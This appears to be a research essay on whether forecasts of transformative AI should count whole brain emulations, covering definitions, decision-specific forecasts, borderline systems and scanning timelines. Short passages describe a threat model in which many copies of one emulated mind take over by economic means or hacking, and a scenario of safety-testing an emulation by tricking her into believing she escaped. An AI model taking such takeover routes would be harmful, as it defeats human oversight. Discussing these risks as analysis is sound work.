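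In one future that Cold Takes describes, regulators give digital people full legal rights. Each new digital person starts with a prepaid hosting contract that can keep it running until at least 100 years after its original's date of birth, and digital people who copy themselves must offer their copies similar security. If that rule applied in full, an emulated accountant of 40 who wanted a copy of herself for one busy afternoon would have to buy it sixty years of hosting. The copy could run more cheaply by retiring to a very slow speed, but the economy would still grow more slowly than if copying were free. Companies have no such obligation when they start another copy of a chatbot.

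De novo AI might have a further advantage. Karnofsky points out that AI systems, unlike digital copies of humans, might not be attached to their existing personalities, and might quickly make any edit to their own minds that improved their work. So a mind's origin probably affects its impact to some extent. This weakens the argument only slightly, because a revolution caused by emulations could be slower than one caused by de novo AI and still be bigger than the industrial revolution.

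### The technical route

Karnofsky had specific reasons for choosing AI over the other entries on his list. AI was a dynamic field with striking recent progress, he could see how a small number of further breakthroughs might extend that progress to transformative technology, and nobody could name a clear obstacle. These are facts about a field of research. They suggest another purpose for the term, one that would exclude emulations:

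1. People use a timeline forecast to summarise the evidence about a technology's progress.
2. The evidence about de novo AI comes from computing and machine learning, while the evidence about emulation comes largely from brain scanning and neuroscience.
3. A single date for both hides which evidence should move it.
4. Therefore, a forecast of transformative AI should leave emulations out.

Karnofsky's forecast is an example of such a summary. He based his figure of at least 10% within twenty years largely on conversations with technical advisers about deep learning. They listed core open problems, meaning kinds of reasoning that people could manage and machines could not, and discussed how researchers might solve them. Part of the background was a drop in the error rate on a standard image-recognition test, from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015. A longer or more varied list of problems could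 have led him to a much lower estimate. A faster electron microscope presumably would not have changed his estimate, since he thought none of the problems clearly required more direct study of the brain.

Karnofsky also contrasted AI with the life sciences, where he could often identify several hard steps that would each take a long time because of slow experiments and regulation. His example was growing meat from stem cells. Brain emulation looks much more like this kind of research than like deep learning. He therefore defined transformative AI by its effect but based his forecast on a particular way of reaching it, and Cotra and Davidson later did the same.

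Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, gives the most detailed account of the claim that emulation and de novo AI depend on different evidence. He argues that enough computing hardware and AI research would suffice for de novo AI. Emulation needs hardware too, but it also needs neuroscience and, he thinks, probes small enough to record activity inside the synapses of a living brain. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon lists hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience as requirements for emulation, and suspects that the neuroscience will take longest. The lists differ over the probes, but on both, hardware is the only main requirement that emulation shares with de novo AI.

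Brain emulation and de novo AI also have different signs of progress. 80,000 Hours expects researchers to emulate a roundworm well before they emulate a person, which would give the world some warning. Davy Deng, a doctoral student who works on digital brains at MIT's McGovern Institute, calls the worm the most promising starting point. A convincing worm emulation would matter a great deal to forecasts of human emulation but very little to forecasts of de novo AI.

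Emulation also exposes a weakness in Muehlhauser's advice to forecast what machines can do. An emulated worm or mouse can't do any job, so someone who tracked emulation only by counting the jobs it could do would see nothing for decades and then a sudden leap when the method worked on a human brain. Even a forecaster who watched the laboratories closely would have trouble judging how near that leap was, because scientists have not agreed on what makes an emulation good enough, as a researcher points out on the McGovern Institute's page.

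Progress in AI and progress in brain emulation are partly linked. Faster chips help both, and Eth notes that better AI would speed up neuroscience and the design of tiny probes, so a breakthrough in machine learning should bring both forecast dates forward. But a breakthrough in microscopy would mostly affect the date for emulation, and someone who sees only a combined date can't tell which kind of breakthrough changed it.

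Suppose de novo AI has a 40% chance of transforming the world by 2050, emulation has a 20% chance, and the two are independent. The combined chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.6 × 0.8, or 52%. If a laboratory then emulates a mouse and the chance for emulation doubles to 40%, the combined figure rises to 64%. It would also rise to 64% without any change in neuroscience if new machine learning results raised the chance for de novo AI to 55%. A government would want to respond very differently to these two developments, but it couldn't tell from the combined figure which had occurred.

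The natural reply is that the first arrival of anything can have several causes. An insurer estimating the chance that a house will burn down adds up the risks from wiring, cooking and lightning, even though these are different subjects. De novo AI is a mixture too, since it could come from machine learning, hand-written code or both. If every difference in evidence required a separate term, "transformative AI" would have to be split up even if it excluded emulation.

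This reply seems right, so the argument justifies publishing the parts alongside the total, but not leaving emulations out of the total. An insurer can set a premium from the overall risk of fire, but needs to know how much of that risk comes from the wiring to tell the owner whether to rewire the house.

Excluding brain emulations may still make forecasts clearer, because most people who hear a forecast about AI in 2026 will think of chatbots and the companies that train them, however the forecast defines the term.

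Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* avoids the problem by using a separate name for the outcome. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online guide to the book, describes AI and whole brain emulation as two possible routes to superintelligence, the first by writing intelligent algorithms and the second by replicating a brain. "Transformative AI" names both the outcome and one route to it, which is probably why the arguments from effect and from route can both seem correct.

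### Risk and preparation

Many people who ask when transformative AI will arrive are worried about it. This suggests a different argument for excluding emulations:

1. People want the date mainly to learn how long they have to make AI safe.
2. Emulations would pose different dangers from de novo AI and would need different preparations.
3. A date that includes emulations would therefore give safety researchers the wrong deadline.
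4. Therefore, a forecast of transformative AI should leave emulations out.

The claim about what people want is only partly true. Karnofsky published his definition as background to making the risks of advanced AI a priority, and he wrote that his forecast was one reason he ranked the cause so highly. But he kept risk out of the definition and wanted the term to cover potential benefits too. A labour ministry might want to know the same date even if it wasn't worried about catastrophe. So the argument can show at most what safety researchers need.

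#### Reasons to think emulations are safer

The main reason to expect emulations to be safer is that they would start with human motives. Eth explains that designers of de novo AI have to find a way to give a machine any chosen set of values, and also have to specify human values, such as fairness, in a form the machine can use. An emulation of a decent person would already have that person's values. Salamon calls emulations "a relatively known quantity" for the same reason.

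Human minds are also more familiar. Eth suggests that psychologists and psychiatrists could screen emulations for antisocial tendencies, and 80,000 Hours thinks long experience with human intelligence could make emulations easier to interpret than other AI. Eth adds that brains tolerate small faults, so minor mistakes in a copy might not matter much.

These points are reasonable, but each has limits. 80,000 Hours notes that people can be selfish and cruel, and that human motives might not survive in a strange digital environment. Even small faults could matter, since a modest dose of alcohol changes a person's judgement while leaving the brain working. A slightly inaccurate emulation could likewise pass a short interview without having the original's character.

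Eth also argues that a dangerous emulation would be easier to stop than a dangerous de novo AI. An emulation would begin at about human level, and the brain's messy design would make it hard to improve. The world already contains billions of people, and none of them has managed to take it over. De novo AI might be far more capable than any human when it first arrives and might improve itself quickly.

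#### Copying, speed and alteration

Eth's comparison works for a single emulation but much less well for an industry of them. Salamon points out that people can copy a digital mind as fast as any other software. If plenty of computers were already available when the first emulation arrived, there could soon be billions of copies. The billions of people today have competing goals and get in one another's way, but a billion copies of one ambitious person might cooperate much better, at least at first. Salamon warns that such a clan could take over by economic means or by hacking.

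The speed of emulations could help or harm. Salamon imagines an arms race in which the leading country is four years ahead, as she says the United States was with the atomic bomb. If the leader had emulations that ran a thousand times faster than people, its researchers would have four thousand years of thinking time in which to make more advanced AI safe. This would help only if the leader spent the time on safety, which a reckless leader might not do.

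Owners could also save an emulated worker when she was most productive or most loyal, and restart her from that point whenever she began to change. They could try out edits and copy whichever version worked best. Salamon warns that once people start editing, brains "can become inhuman fast", and the more an owner edits an emulation, the weaker the argument from human motives becomes.

Even without edits, somebody has to choose whom to copy. Eth expects the first emulations to be more ethical than average, since the public would debate the choice and most people would prefer to copy someone better than themselves. He concedes that this might not last in the economy Hanson predicts, where employers copy whichever ems earn the most. Hanson does expect typical ems to be smarter, more patient and less prone to mistakes than most people today, and sees weak evidence that they would be more law-abiding.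 An em economy might therefore be quite good at avoiding accidents. But Eth notes that it would also be fiercely competitive, and firms might treat safety as a luxury.

#### Misuse and moral standing

Emulations raise the usual fear about de novo AI, that a machine will harm people, but people might also harm the emulations. Karnofsky observes that whoever controls a digital person's virtual environment has almost unlimited power over that person. Without legal protection, anyone with a server could copy digital people, experiment on them and force them to work. A dictator could program a whole community's environment to return to an earlier state whenever he was about to lose power, so his rule might never end. Karnofsky adds that the same technique could permanently protect human rights.

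Preparing for brain emulation would involve courts, property law and computer security more than research on how to give machines good goals. Eckersley and Sandberg conclude that emulation would be comparatively safe if owners could enforce their rights over computing time, and more likely to destabilise international politics if computing time were easy to steal. They also think, broadly, that emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. Safety researchers usually want de novo AI to come later, so one deadline could not serve both them and the people preparing for emulation.

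All of this matters more if emulations can suffer, and Cold Takes argues that accurate ones could. In its thought experiment, a surgeon replaces your neurons one at a time with electronic devices that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did, so you behave as before. If your experience faded along the way, you might notice and mention it, but the devices rule out any such change in behaviour. At the end you have an electronic brain and, on this argument, the same experiences.

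*Digital people* (Long, 2022) sets out a reply from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. What a neuron does may depend on its fine chemical and biological details, in which case no silicon device could take over its role and the surgeon could never make the first replacement. This objection is serious, but a lawmaker who thought emulations had even a modest chance of being conscious would still have reason to prepare for them.

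Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, show how hard it could be to deal with an AI that is dangerous and also has moral standing. They imagine Emma, an emulation that a company builds from brain scans of thousands of volunteers. To test whether she is safe, the company repeatedly tricks her into believing that she has escaped. When she makes a bad choice, engineers erase her memory, adjust her brain and test her again. One stage of this lasts about ten million subjective years for Emma, but just under two calendar years. Bradley and Saad list ten ways the company plausibly wrongs her, including deceiving, brainwashing and confining her, deleting her copies and making her work without pay.

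The company might offer to compensate Emma for the harm with a great deal of pleasure afterwards. Bradley and Saad reply that a later benefit doesn't generally erase a wrong, and that a gift to one copy does nothing for a copy the company has already deleted.

This undermines some of the optimism about safety. Salamon saw an advantage in being able to test an emulation, restart it from the beginning and test it again, until it behaved predictably enough for a carefully limited role. She acknowledged that moral objections might prevent this. Emma's story shows why they might, since an emulation may be safest when its makers do things to it that would be monstrous to do to a human.

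Moral standing does not neatly separate emulations from de novo AI. Bradley and Saad apply the same ten challenges to advanced successors of today's language models, in case those systems also merit moral consideration. The difference seems to be how confident people would be, since most would find it easier to believe that a detailed working copy of a human brain could suffer.

Emulations would therefore need different preparations, but it is unclear whether they would be safer overall.

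#### What follows for the deadline

Safety researchers may need to account for emulations when they set their deadline. Salamon argues that a world with emulations is "not a stable state", because if human researchers can design advanced AI, emulated ones can do it faster. Eth cites an estimate by Hanson that emulations might typically think about a thousand times faster than people, which would fit ten years of thinking into less than four days. Experiments and computer runs would slow them down, but de novo AI could still follow emulation very quickly. Biological humans would then have to prepare before emulations arrived, so the inclusive date would be the better deadline. If emulations ran at about human speed, de novo AI could arrive many years after them.

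Rapid succession also affects whether people should want emulation to come first. Eth reports Bostrom's argument that de novo AI will eventually be the more powerful technology, so humanity has to survive its arrival either way. If emulation comes first, humanity faces two dangerous transitions instead of one.

If emulation arrives first, the total risk of catastrophe is 1 − (1 − *e*)(1 − *d*), where *e* is the chance that emulation's arrival causes a catastrophe and *d* is the chance that de novo AI causes one if it arrives afterwards. Suppose that de novo AI would carry a 20% risk if it came first and that *e* is 5%. Emulation first is then safer only if it reduces the risk from de novo AI from 20% to below about 16%.

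Eth thinks that emulation would substantially reduce the later risk from de novo AI. Fast, capable and carefully chosen emulations would be well suited to making such AI safe, and if they failed, biological humans would be even less likely to succeed. This argument is persuasive if the best emulations are in charge of the work, but less so if they are competing with thousands of others who care more about finishing first.

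Karnofsky expects the opposite order, in which advanced AI comes first and could quickly lead to digital people. A diagram at the top of his essay shows transformative AI and digital people separately. According to Cold Takes, neuroscientists seem nowhere near understanding the brain well enough to start uploading people, and nobody has a good way to forecast when they will. Digital people could arrive within decades only because something else, mainly advanced AI, might dramatically speed up science.

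If this is right, AI safety researchers can use the date for de novo AI, because including emulations will not change it. The diagram is also the closest Karnofsky comes to saying that emulations are not transformative AI. But it shows the order in which he expects things to happen, and someone who expects emulations to come second can still think they would count if they came first.

### Which forecast a decision needs

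The three arguments conflict largely because people use forecasts to make different decisions. Muehlhauser recognised this when he suggested changing the definition of high-level machine intelligence to suit the question. For someone interested in jobs, he proposed machines that could replace median workers in 70% of occupations after at most a year of training, at the same cost as a human worker. For someone worried about losing control of AI, he proposed machines that could match a 90th-percentile worker in a few critical fields, such as AI research, computer security and negotiation, after a month of training and regardless of cost. Forecasters can use the same approach to decide whether to include emulations.

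A labour ministry should count brain emulations as transformative AI in its forecasts. A bookkeeper who loses her job to an emulation needs as much help as one who loses it to de novo AI, and needs it just as soon. The ministry can ignore emulations that cost far more than she does, because nobody will replace her with one.

Safety researchers who study how to give de novo AI good goals need a forecast that covers only de novo AI. They should also watch for the first emulations that can do AI research, since these might make de novo AI arrive much sooner. A high price for such emulations would reassure these researchers less than it reassures the labour ministry, because a government in an arms race might pay it.

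A foundation deciding whether to prepare for radical change at all needs a forecast that includes brain emulations. To choose between fields, it needs separate forecasts for emulation and other AI, because grants for brain scanning and machine-learning safety fund very different work. It might also want to know how likely emulation is to arrive before other AI, and the median date for each isn't enough to calculate this. 80,000 Hours thinks that work on emulation could be extremely valuable for someone who is pessimistic about other AI, provided that the work makes emulation substantially more likely to arrive first.

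Lawmakers deciding what rights digital persons should have need a forecast of emulation alone, whatever its cost, because even a single emulation that cost a billion dollars could have a claim not to be deleted. They may need to act before any human emulation exists, because emulated animals will almost certainly come first and, as Sandberg (2014) notes in *Ethics of brain emulations*, would have uncertain moral status. Given Bradley and Saad's argument, a separate forecast for de novo AI that might merit moral consideration would also be useful.

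Laws that restrict dangerous AI, however, can fail if they cover only one route to powerful AI, as a story by Bradley and Saad illustrates. In the story, governments react to a series of AI disasters in the 2030s by banning any system more advanced than a model called GPT-7. Decades later, the makers of a system called Emma can work on her legally because their research involves no model that exceeds GPT-7 on the relevant benchmarks.

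| Decision | Forecast it needs | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Labour policy | Inclusive, limited to systems that cost about as much as a worker | People lose their jobs at the same time whichever kind of machine replaces them |
| Safety research on de novo AI | Exclusive, at any cost, with a separate date for emulations that can do AI research | The research addresses designed or trained systems, but fast emulations could bring those systems forward |
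| Philanthropy: whether to prepare for radical change | Inclusive | The size of the change matters more than its source |
| Philanthropy: which field to fund | Separate forecasts, and the probability that emulation comes first | Grants for brain scanning and for machine-learning safety buy different things |
| Law on the rights of digital persons | Emulation alone, at any cost, with an earlier date for animal emulations | Even one very expensive emulation might have rights |
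| Law restricting dangerous AI | Inclusive, at any cost | A law that covers only one route leaves the other open |

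## Systems between an emulation and an AI

Some of these decisions need a forecast that excludes emulations, which is hard to specify. The Manifold market on uploading uses the phrase "non-brain-emulation AI", which clearly excludes a faithful copy of a brain and includes a chatbot. It is less clear how to classify the many systems people could build in between, and some companies and universities have already started building them. A forecaster who excludes emulations needs a boundary that a stranger could apply to all of these systems.

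### Six cases

Suppose a company scans the brain of Ruth, a tax accountant, and runs a faithful copy. The copy remembers her clients and her childhood. It is clearly an emulation, and it is also an upload.

The company could instead pool scans of many people to build a generic emulation, with nobody's memories. This may be a normal stage on the way to an upload. Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who founded the Carboncopies Foundation, has argued in a podcast interview that builders need to know that a model works like a human hippocampus (a brain region that is vital for memory) before they can ask whether it works like a particular person's. They would then use data from that person's brain to make the model specific to that person.

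A frozen emulation of Ruth would keep her connections fixed, so it couldn't learn, and it is unclear whether it would count as an emulation. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons argues that any viable emulation must include connections that change with use, along with the wiring diagram, accurate neural activity, hormones and some cells other than neurons. But the 2026 essay *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* observes that the minimum standard in the 2025 report by Zanichelli and colleagues, which Schons co-wrote, doesn't seem to require changing connections.

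According to the essay, a frozen copy would probably be about as useful as a modern language model. Builders might try to improve it by adding learning rules trained to work well, without knowing whether real neurons follow them. In the essay's scenario, such a patched emulation would seem human for half a minute, then slowly become more alien as the added rules came to dominate its behavior.

A detailed emulation would need a great deal of computing power, so the company might also compress it. Engineers already compress language models by distillation, which means training a small network to reproduce the outputs of a large one. A distilled Ruth would be a network of ordinary artificial neurons trained to respond as her emulation does, and its parts need not correspond to cells in her brain.

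Whether a distilled Ruth is still an emulation depends partly on what it learned to imitate. The Carboncopies Foundation defines an emulation as a system that reproduces another system's relevant behaviours "by recreating the internal dynamics at some level of detail". One of its examples is a program that runs old Commodore 64 software by reproducing the computer's instructions and timing, but not every circuit. If the company trained the small network on the activity of each region of Ruth's emulated brain, the network might meet this definition at a coarse level of detail. A network trained only on what the emulation wrote and did would meet it by chance, if at all. Such a network would also be hard to train on long-term changes, because the company would have to run the emulation for ten subjective years to show how Ruth's opinions change over that time.

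Other builders want to use the brain's methods without copying a particular brain. They might study how neurons adjust their connections, write a similar rule into a program and train the program on whatever task they like. The result could have a brain-like learning rule but otherwise resemble a chatbot.

Finally, someone could train a language model on everything Ruth wrote, or on recordings of her brain activity. The model might sound like her, but it would have to invent whatever the data left out, just like the diary model that Zanichelli and colleagues describe.

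### Four tests

The table applies four possible tests to these systems.

| System | Did its makers copy it from a scan? | Does it keep a person's memories and personality? | Do its makers understand why it works? | Where did its abilities come from? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upload | Yes | Yes | The parts, not the whole | A brain |
| Generic human emulation | Yes, from several brains | No | The parts, not the whole | Human brains |
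| Frozen emulation | Yes | Yes, but it can't add to them | The parts, not the whole | A brain |
| Distilled emulation | Only indirectly | Perhaps | No | A brain, by way of training |
| Brain-inspired AI | No, except for any borrowed circuits | No | The borrowed idea, but not what the system learned | Mostly training |
| Language model trained on one person | No | It imitates them | No | Training |

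The identity test is the least useful for forecasting because it groups a generic emulation with a chatbot rather than with an upload, although either kind of emulation could take Ruth's job.

Judging systems by whether they were copied or by the source of their abilities gives the same result for most of the table, but not for the distilled emulation. Training set all of its connections, so its makers copied none of them, yet everything it can do came from Ruth's brain.

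The source of a system's abilities can also be unclear. An upload of Ruth who later took a law degree would owe her legal skills to training. Chatbots learned from text that human brains produced, and Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, calls language models "a kind of low-fidelity emulation" in the comments on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*. If abilities that reach a machine through writing count as coming from a brain, almost every system passes the test. Schons would not use "emulation" this way. He argues that language models don't even simulate brains, because their architecture is different, much as an aeroplane flies without copying a bird's feathers and muscles.

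### Opaque and transparent systems

The understanding test goes back at least to *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft*, the 2011 document in which Muehlhauser and Salamon introduced the term "digital intelligence". They listed four types: transparent AI, opaque AI, whole brain emulations, and hybrids of any of these. Programmers write the code of a transparent AI explicitly and largely understand it. The creators of an opaque AI lack that understanding, perhaps because different teams wrote its modules in different languages.

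The draft gives the human brain as its example of an opaque system, so a copy of a brain would presumably be opaque too. One reader objected that an emulation would be very opaque and that transparency is a matter of degree. Another compared the list to sorting higher animals into mammals, birds with light feathers and birds with dark feathers.

In 2011 the distinction at least separated emulations from much of AI. The draft's examples of transparent systems include many of the reinforcement learners of the time, programs that learn from reward. The distinction separates emulations from much less of AI now. Engineers choose a neural network's architecture and training method, but training sets the strengths of billions of connections, and engineers mostly can't tell from those numbers why the network gives a particular answer. The makers of an emulation would be in a similar position. They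 would know the rule that each neuron follows but might not know how the whole brain does a task such as filling in a tax return. A forecaster who excluded opaque systems would therefore exclude nearly all of today's leading AI as well as emulations.

The word "understand" is also ambiguous. Byrnes gives the example of a program file that factorises large numbers, which is much easier to run than to learn the method from. Emulation seems to need only the kind of understanding that lets people run the file, and Koene used to emphasise this. He now thinks this view is a bit naive, because builders also have to check that they collected the right data and chose the right model, which requires knowing a lot about how brains work. Byrnes agrees, and made the case again in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*.

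If they are right, the makers of the first human emulation might understand it better than today's engineers understand their chatbots. The test would then separate the two, but the emulation would be the more transparent one. Because the boundary could reverse in this way, it is no use in a forecasting question.

### What deserves the name

When Byrnes discussed Koene's interview online, a reader suggested avoiding most of the neuroscience by recording a huge amount of someone's brain activity and behaviour, training a network to predict what comes next, and then letting the network run on its own predictions. The reader concluded that the result would be an emulated human. Another reader had been trying to popularise the name "brain imitation learning" for the same approach.

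Byrnes replied that it would not be an emulation in the usual sense, since it would offer little of what people want from one. Some people want to survive as software, but if Ruth never thought about a particular childhood afternoon while the device was recording, that memory would be in her synapses and not in the data. Other people want a digital mind they can trust because it has the motives of someone they already trust. Byrnes thinks human motives depend heavily on things like pain, hunger and hormones, and that the brain handles these in deep regions that are hard to record. He allowed that a network might learn to fill the gaps, but thought there would be much less reason to trust it.

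This answer is useful to someone who hopes to live forever or to make AI safe. It is less useful to a forecaster, because a network that predicted Ruth well enough to do her job would affect the economy much as an upload would, however many of her childhood memories it had lost. The forecaster has a different reason to call such a network AI. Building it doesn't require scanning synapses, so its arrival depends on recording devices and machine learning, and it could come long before or long after a true emulation.

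### Real systems near the line

Nobody has built a human version of most of these systems, but several projects from 2026 already raise the same problems. Eon Systems' virtual fly is part emulation and part de novo AI, although The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* presented it as an alternative to building AI. The main brain model takes its wiring from a scanned fly. The visual system is a separate network, which, according to the Carboncopies Foundation, was built from a template of the fly's circuits and then trained on a task, so it doesn't describe any particular fly. Eon Systems says it slightly modified other researchers' walking controllers, which had learned by imitating real flies, and chose by hand how strongly each command neuron should affect the body.

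Two weeks after Eon's announcement, another team showed that a model built on an animal's wiring doesn't necessarily get its abilities from that wiring. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes a neural network based on the connectome of a nematode worm that controls the simulated body of a fruit fly. Worms have no legs, so any skill in using them can't have come from the worm's brain. It most likely came from the deep-learning techniques the researchers used.

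The word "scan" can mislead as well. In November 2026, Stanford University announced a project to build a "digital twin" of the human brain. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the team plans to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of imaging from roughly 100 people, or around 140 hours each. The team will use magnetic resonance scanners, which track blood flow and oxygen, and magnetoencephalography, which detects the magnetic fields that active neurons produce. Neither method shows synapses. Despite its name, the twin would be a model trained on combined brain recordings from many people.

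In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated a network of 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has. The model has the form of an emulation, but most of its detail is guesswork. Schons reports that the researchers extrapolated the wiring from a magnetic resonance scan of one author's brain, and that the scan was far too coarse to show single cells. They also gave each neuron an average of only 600 synapses, about a fifth to a tenth of the real number.

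Flourish, a startup that raised $500 million in 2026, is a clearer case. It is reverse-engineering real neurons to build AI that runs on about as much power as a laptop, according to Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish, A $500 Million Startup* (2026). *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* quotes one of its neuroscientists, who wants to collect data at several scales to find the brain's "core algorithm". Emulation builders would want much of the same data, but Flourish's product would be brain-inspired AI because it would contain the algorithm, not a copy of anyone's brain.

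The writer Gwern has proposed training separate neural networks to each reconstruct the data from one region of the brain, while also matching coarse signals from the whole. Researchers could then replace the networks one at a time with more realistic simulations of the tissue. The system would start as AI trained on brain data and might end as an emulation, but no single replacement would obviously turn it from one into the other.

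### Where to draw the line

Copying is the best of the four tests because it groups uploads, generic emulations and frozen emulations together. All three depend on brain scanning, which is why emulation has its own timeline. But the test needs some changes to handle Stanford's twin, the worm-brained fly and the distilled Ruth.

A better version specifies the kind of scan and tests whether the scan matters. A system is an emulation if its builders used a scan that shows individual synapses, and if it would have lost most of its abilities had they built it the same way from a scrambled scan, with neurons connected at random. It is de novo AI if it would have worked about as well with the scrambled scan, or if its builders never used a scan that shows individual synapses.

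An upload with scrambled wiring would be useless, and so would an emulation distilled from it. Counting distilled emulations as emulations makes sense for a forecast, since nobody can distil an emulation before making one. Stanford's twin and a chatbot trained on Ruth's letters are de novo AI because they involve no scan of synapses. The worm-brained fly is probably de novo AI too, since a random network might well have learned to move the same legs. Eon's fly is a mixed case because its feeding response probably depends on the copied wiring, while its walking controllers would work without it.

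This boundary still classifies some systems oddly. A network that learned from very complete recordings of Ruth's brain might think much as she does, but it would count as de novo AI. A patched emulation would count as an emulation even after its added learning rules had made it quite unlike a person. Gwern's gradually improving system would cross the boundary at a point nobody could identify. The test is also hard to apply, because no company would repeat a multibillion-dollar project with a scrambled scan just to settle a forecasting question. Whoever resolved the question would have to judge from a description of how the builders made the system.

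A forecasting question should therefore name the borderline cases instead of relying on the general rule. If it excludes emulations, it should also explicitly exclude smaller networks trained to imitate them. It should explicitly include AI with brain-inspired circuits or learning rules, and models trained on a person's writings or brain recordings. Frozen emulations hardly need a mention, because they are unlikely to transform the economy.

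Patched emulations need the most care because almost any emulation, including one built with the method of Kording and colleagues, will probably contain some machine learning. It would be reasonable to count a system as an emulation if its builders trained the learned parts to match measurements of real neurons, and as de novo AI if the parts that let it learn were trained only for performance.

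## When human brain emulation could arrive

Most published estimates put the first human brain emulation between the late 2040s and the 2070s, though the forecasters acknowledge they could be off by decades. They also differ on what counts as success. A model that behaved like a brain for only five minutes would be a major achievement in neuroscience, but it couldn't do a full day of work such as accounting.

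### What researchers can emulate now

Nobody has convincingly emulated any animal's whole brain, not even that of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only about 300 neurons. Biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986. Forty years later, one of the most advanced simulations, BAAIWorm, models 136 of those neurons and makes a virtual worm zigzag towards food. Its builders checked their model cells against electrical recordings from five neurons and set the rest by grouping similar ones together.

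Part of the difficulty is that the worm's wiring diagram omits some of the signaling between neurons. Researchers stimulated neurons in the worm's head one at a time and measured how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring, because worm neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no worm simulation yet accounts for neuropeptides, a large family of these chemicals.

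Data is also scarce. The best recordings cover about half of the neurons in a worm that is held still, and less than a third in one that can move. According to Schons, no current tracking software can follow a crawling worm as it swings its head and twists its body. One group trained a neural network on recordings from 284 worms, and the network could predict their brain activity for up to about 20 seconds. Extending that to about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms, if the network kept improving with data at the same rate.

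Work on fruit flies has gone better. Their wiring diagram is complete, and in 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues used it to simulate more than 127,000 neurons. They adjusted only one number to fit the data, the overall strength of a synapse, yet 91% of the model's 164 experimental predictions were correct. But those predictions mostly concerned feeding and grooming, and the model couldn't fly, court a mate or learn. Its neurons stayed silent until stimulated, and it had no direct electrical connections between cells.

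Young zebrafish may be the next test of brain emulation. One team recorded about 70,000 neurons in a single larva while it performed tasks, then scanned the same animal's brain with an electron microscope. This lets researchers compare its neural activity with its wiring, which they can rarely do in the same animal. Correcting the wiring diagram has been the slowest part. The Allen Institute reported in May 2026 that scientists expect full emulations of zebrafish and fruit fly brains in three to eight years.

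Nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain, which has about 70 million neurons, 500 times as many as a fly's. The largest densely mapped piece is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons. By January 2025, people had proofread a little over 1,700 of the long fibres that carry those neurons' signals. Current projects aim for ten cubic millimetres, which is only 2% or 3% of the brain.

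The largest human sample is about the same size, which is less than a millionth of the brain. The Fudan University simulation of 86 billion neurons covered only about five minutes of brain activity and ran about 120 times slower than real time. Most of its wiring was guesswork, so it is better evidence about computers than about brains.

### Scanning and tracing 86 billion neurons

Researchers already know how to scan a human brain in enough detail to show its synapses, but doing it in a reasonable time would take an enormous number of microscopes. The fastest electron microscopes scan with a beam split into 91 and, allowing for downtime, image 100 to 200 million voxels (three-dimensional pixels) per second. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that twenty of these microscopes, running at the higher rate, would need about four years to scan a mouse brain. A human brain has about 2,400 times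 the volume, so the same twenty would need nearly ten thousand years.

Scanning a human brain in a decade would take about 30,000 electron microscopes. Advanced microscopes cost between $500,000 and $10 million each, so the equipment alone would cost between $15 billion and $300 billion.

Expansion microscopy might be much cheaper. In one demonstration, it took 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. At that rate, one microscope would need about 900,000 years to image a human brain. But the team used an ordinary laboratory microscope. Faster light microscopes already capture about 56 times as many voxels per second, though at a resolution too coarse for tracing neurons. If engineers could combine that speed with the demonstration's finer resolution, 16,000 microscopes could scan a human brain in a year. At today's price of $175,000 to $250,000 each, the microscopes would cost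 roughly $3 billion to $4 billion.

Researchers can't use the images until the neurons have been traced through them, and this has been the worst bottleneck. Tracing software sometimes splits one neuron into pieces or joins two together, and a single error can attach a whole branch to the wrong cell. In the human sample, experts spent more than 3.5 hours correcting each neuron. Correcting 86 billion neurons at that rate would take about 300 billion hours, or a year of full-time work for 150 million people. This is probably too low, because neurons in a small sample are cut off at its edges. Schons gives 40 hours or more for a complete mouse neuron.

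Automation is improving quickly. Fly researchers cut the time per neuron from about 11 hours in 2018 to less than half an hour a few years later. In 2025 Google released PATHFINDER, a tracing program that learned what real neurons look like and reduces human proofreading about eightyfold. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, estimated that proofreading a whole mouse brain would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Schons now thinks the whole brain could be mapped, including the imaging, for about $100 million.

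Even after an eightyfold improvement, a human brain would still take almost four billion hours of work. Proofreading alone now costs about $1,000 per rodent neuron. Even at a full price of one dollar per neuron, a human wiring diagram would cost $86 billion. Schons calculates that the full price would have to fall to one cent per neuron to bring the total down to about a billion dollars.

Schons and many of the experts he consulted expect software to take over nearly all proofreading soon. This seems plausible, because machine learning can get better at tracing with more examples. Slicing, staining and imaging tissue will be harder to speed up. Schons estimates that even if proofreading were almost entirely automated, the first human wiring diagram would cost about $100 billion at current equipment and storage prices.

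### Working out how the neurons behave

Even with a perfect wiring diagram, researchers would still have to work out how each neuron responds to its inputs. In small animals, they can record much of the brain's activity and adjust the model until it matches the recordings, but they will probably never be able to do this for people. Optical methods can record up to about a million neurons in a mouse, but only near the surface, because brain tissue scatters light. During one set of human brain operations, probes recorded at most about 100 neurons at once, for 10 to 20 minutes. Zanichelli and colleagues think recording every neuron in a human brain will never be possible.

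Human emulation therefore depends on predicting what neurons do from their structure and chemistry, as Kording and colleagues propose. Schons calls this approach speculative and surprisingly underexplored, and suggests studies costing tens of millions of dollars to find out what data it would need. Until someone does them, forecasters can't tell whether a human scan needs to record a few kinds of molecule at each synapse or hundreds. Recording more kinds would take more rounds of staining and imaging, each adding time and expense, so the answer could change the scanning estimates considerably.

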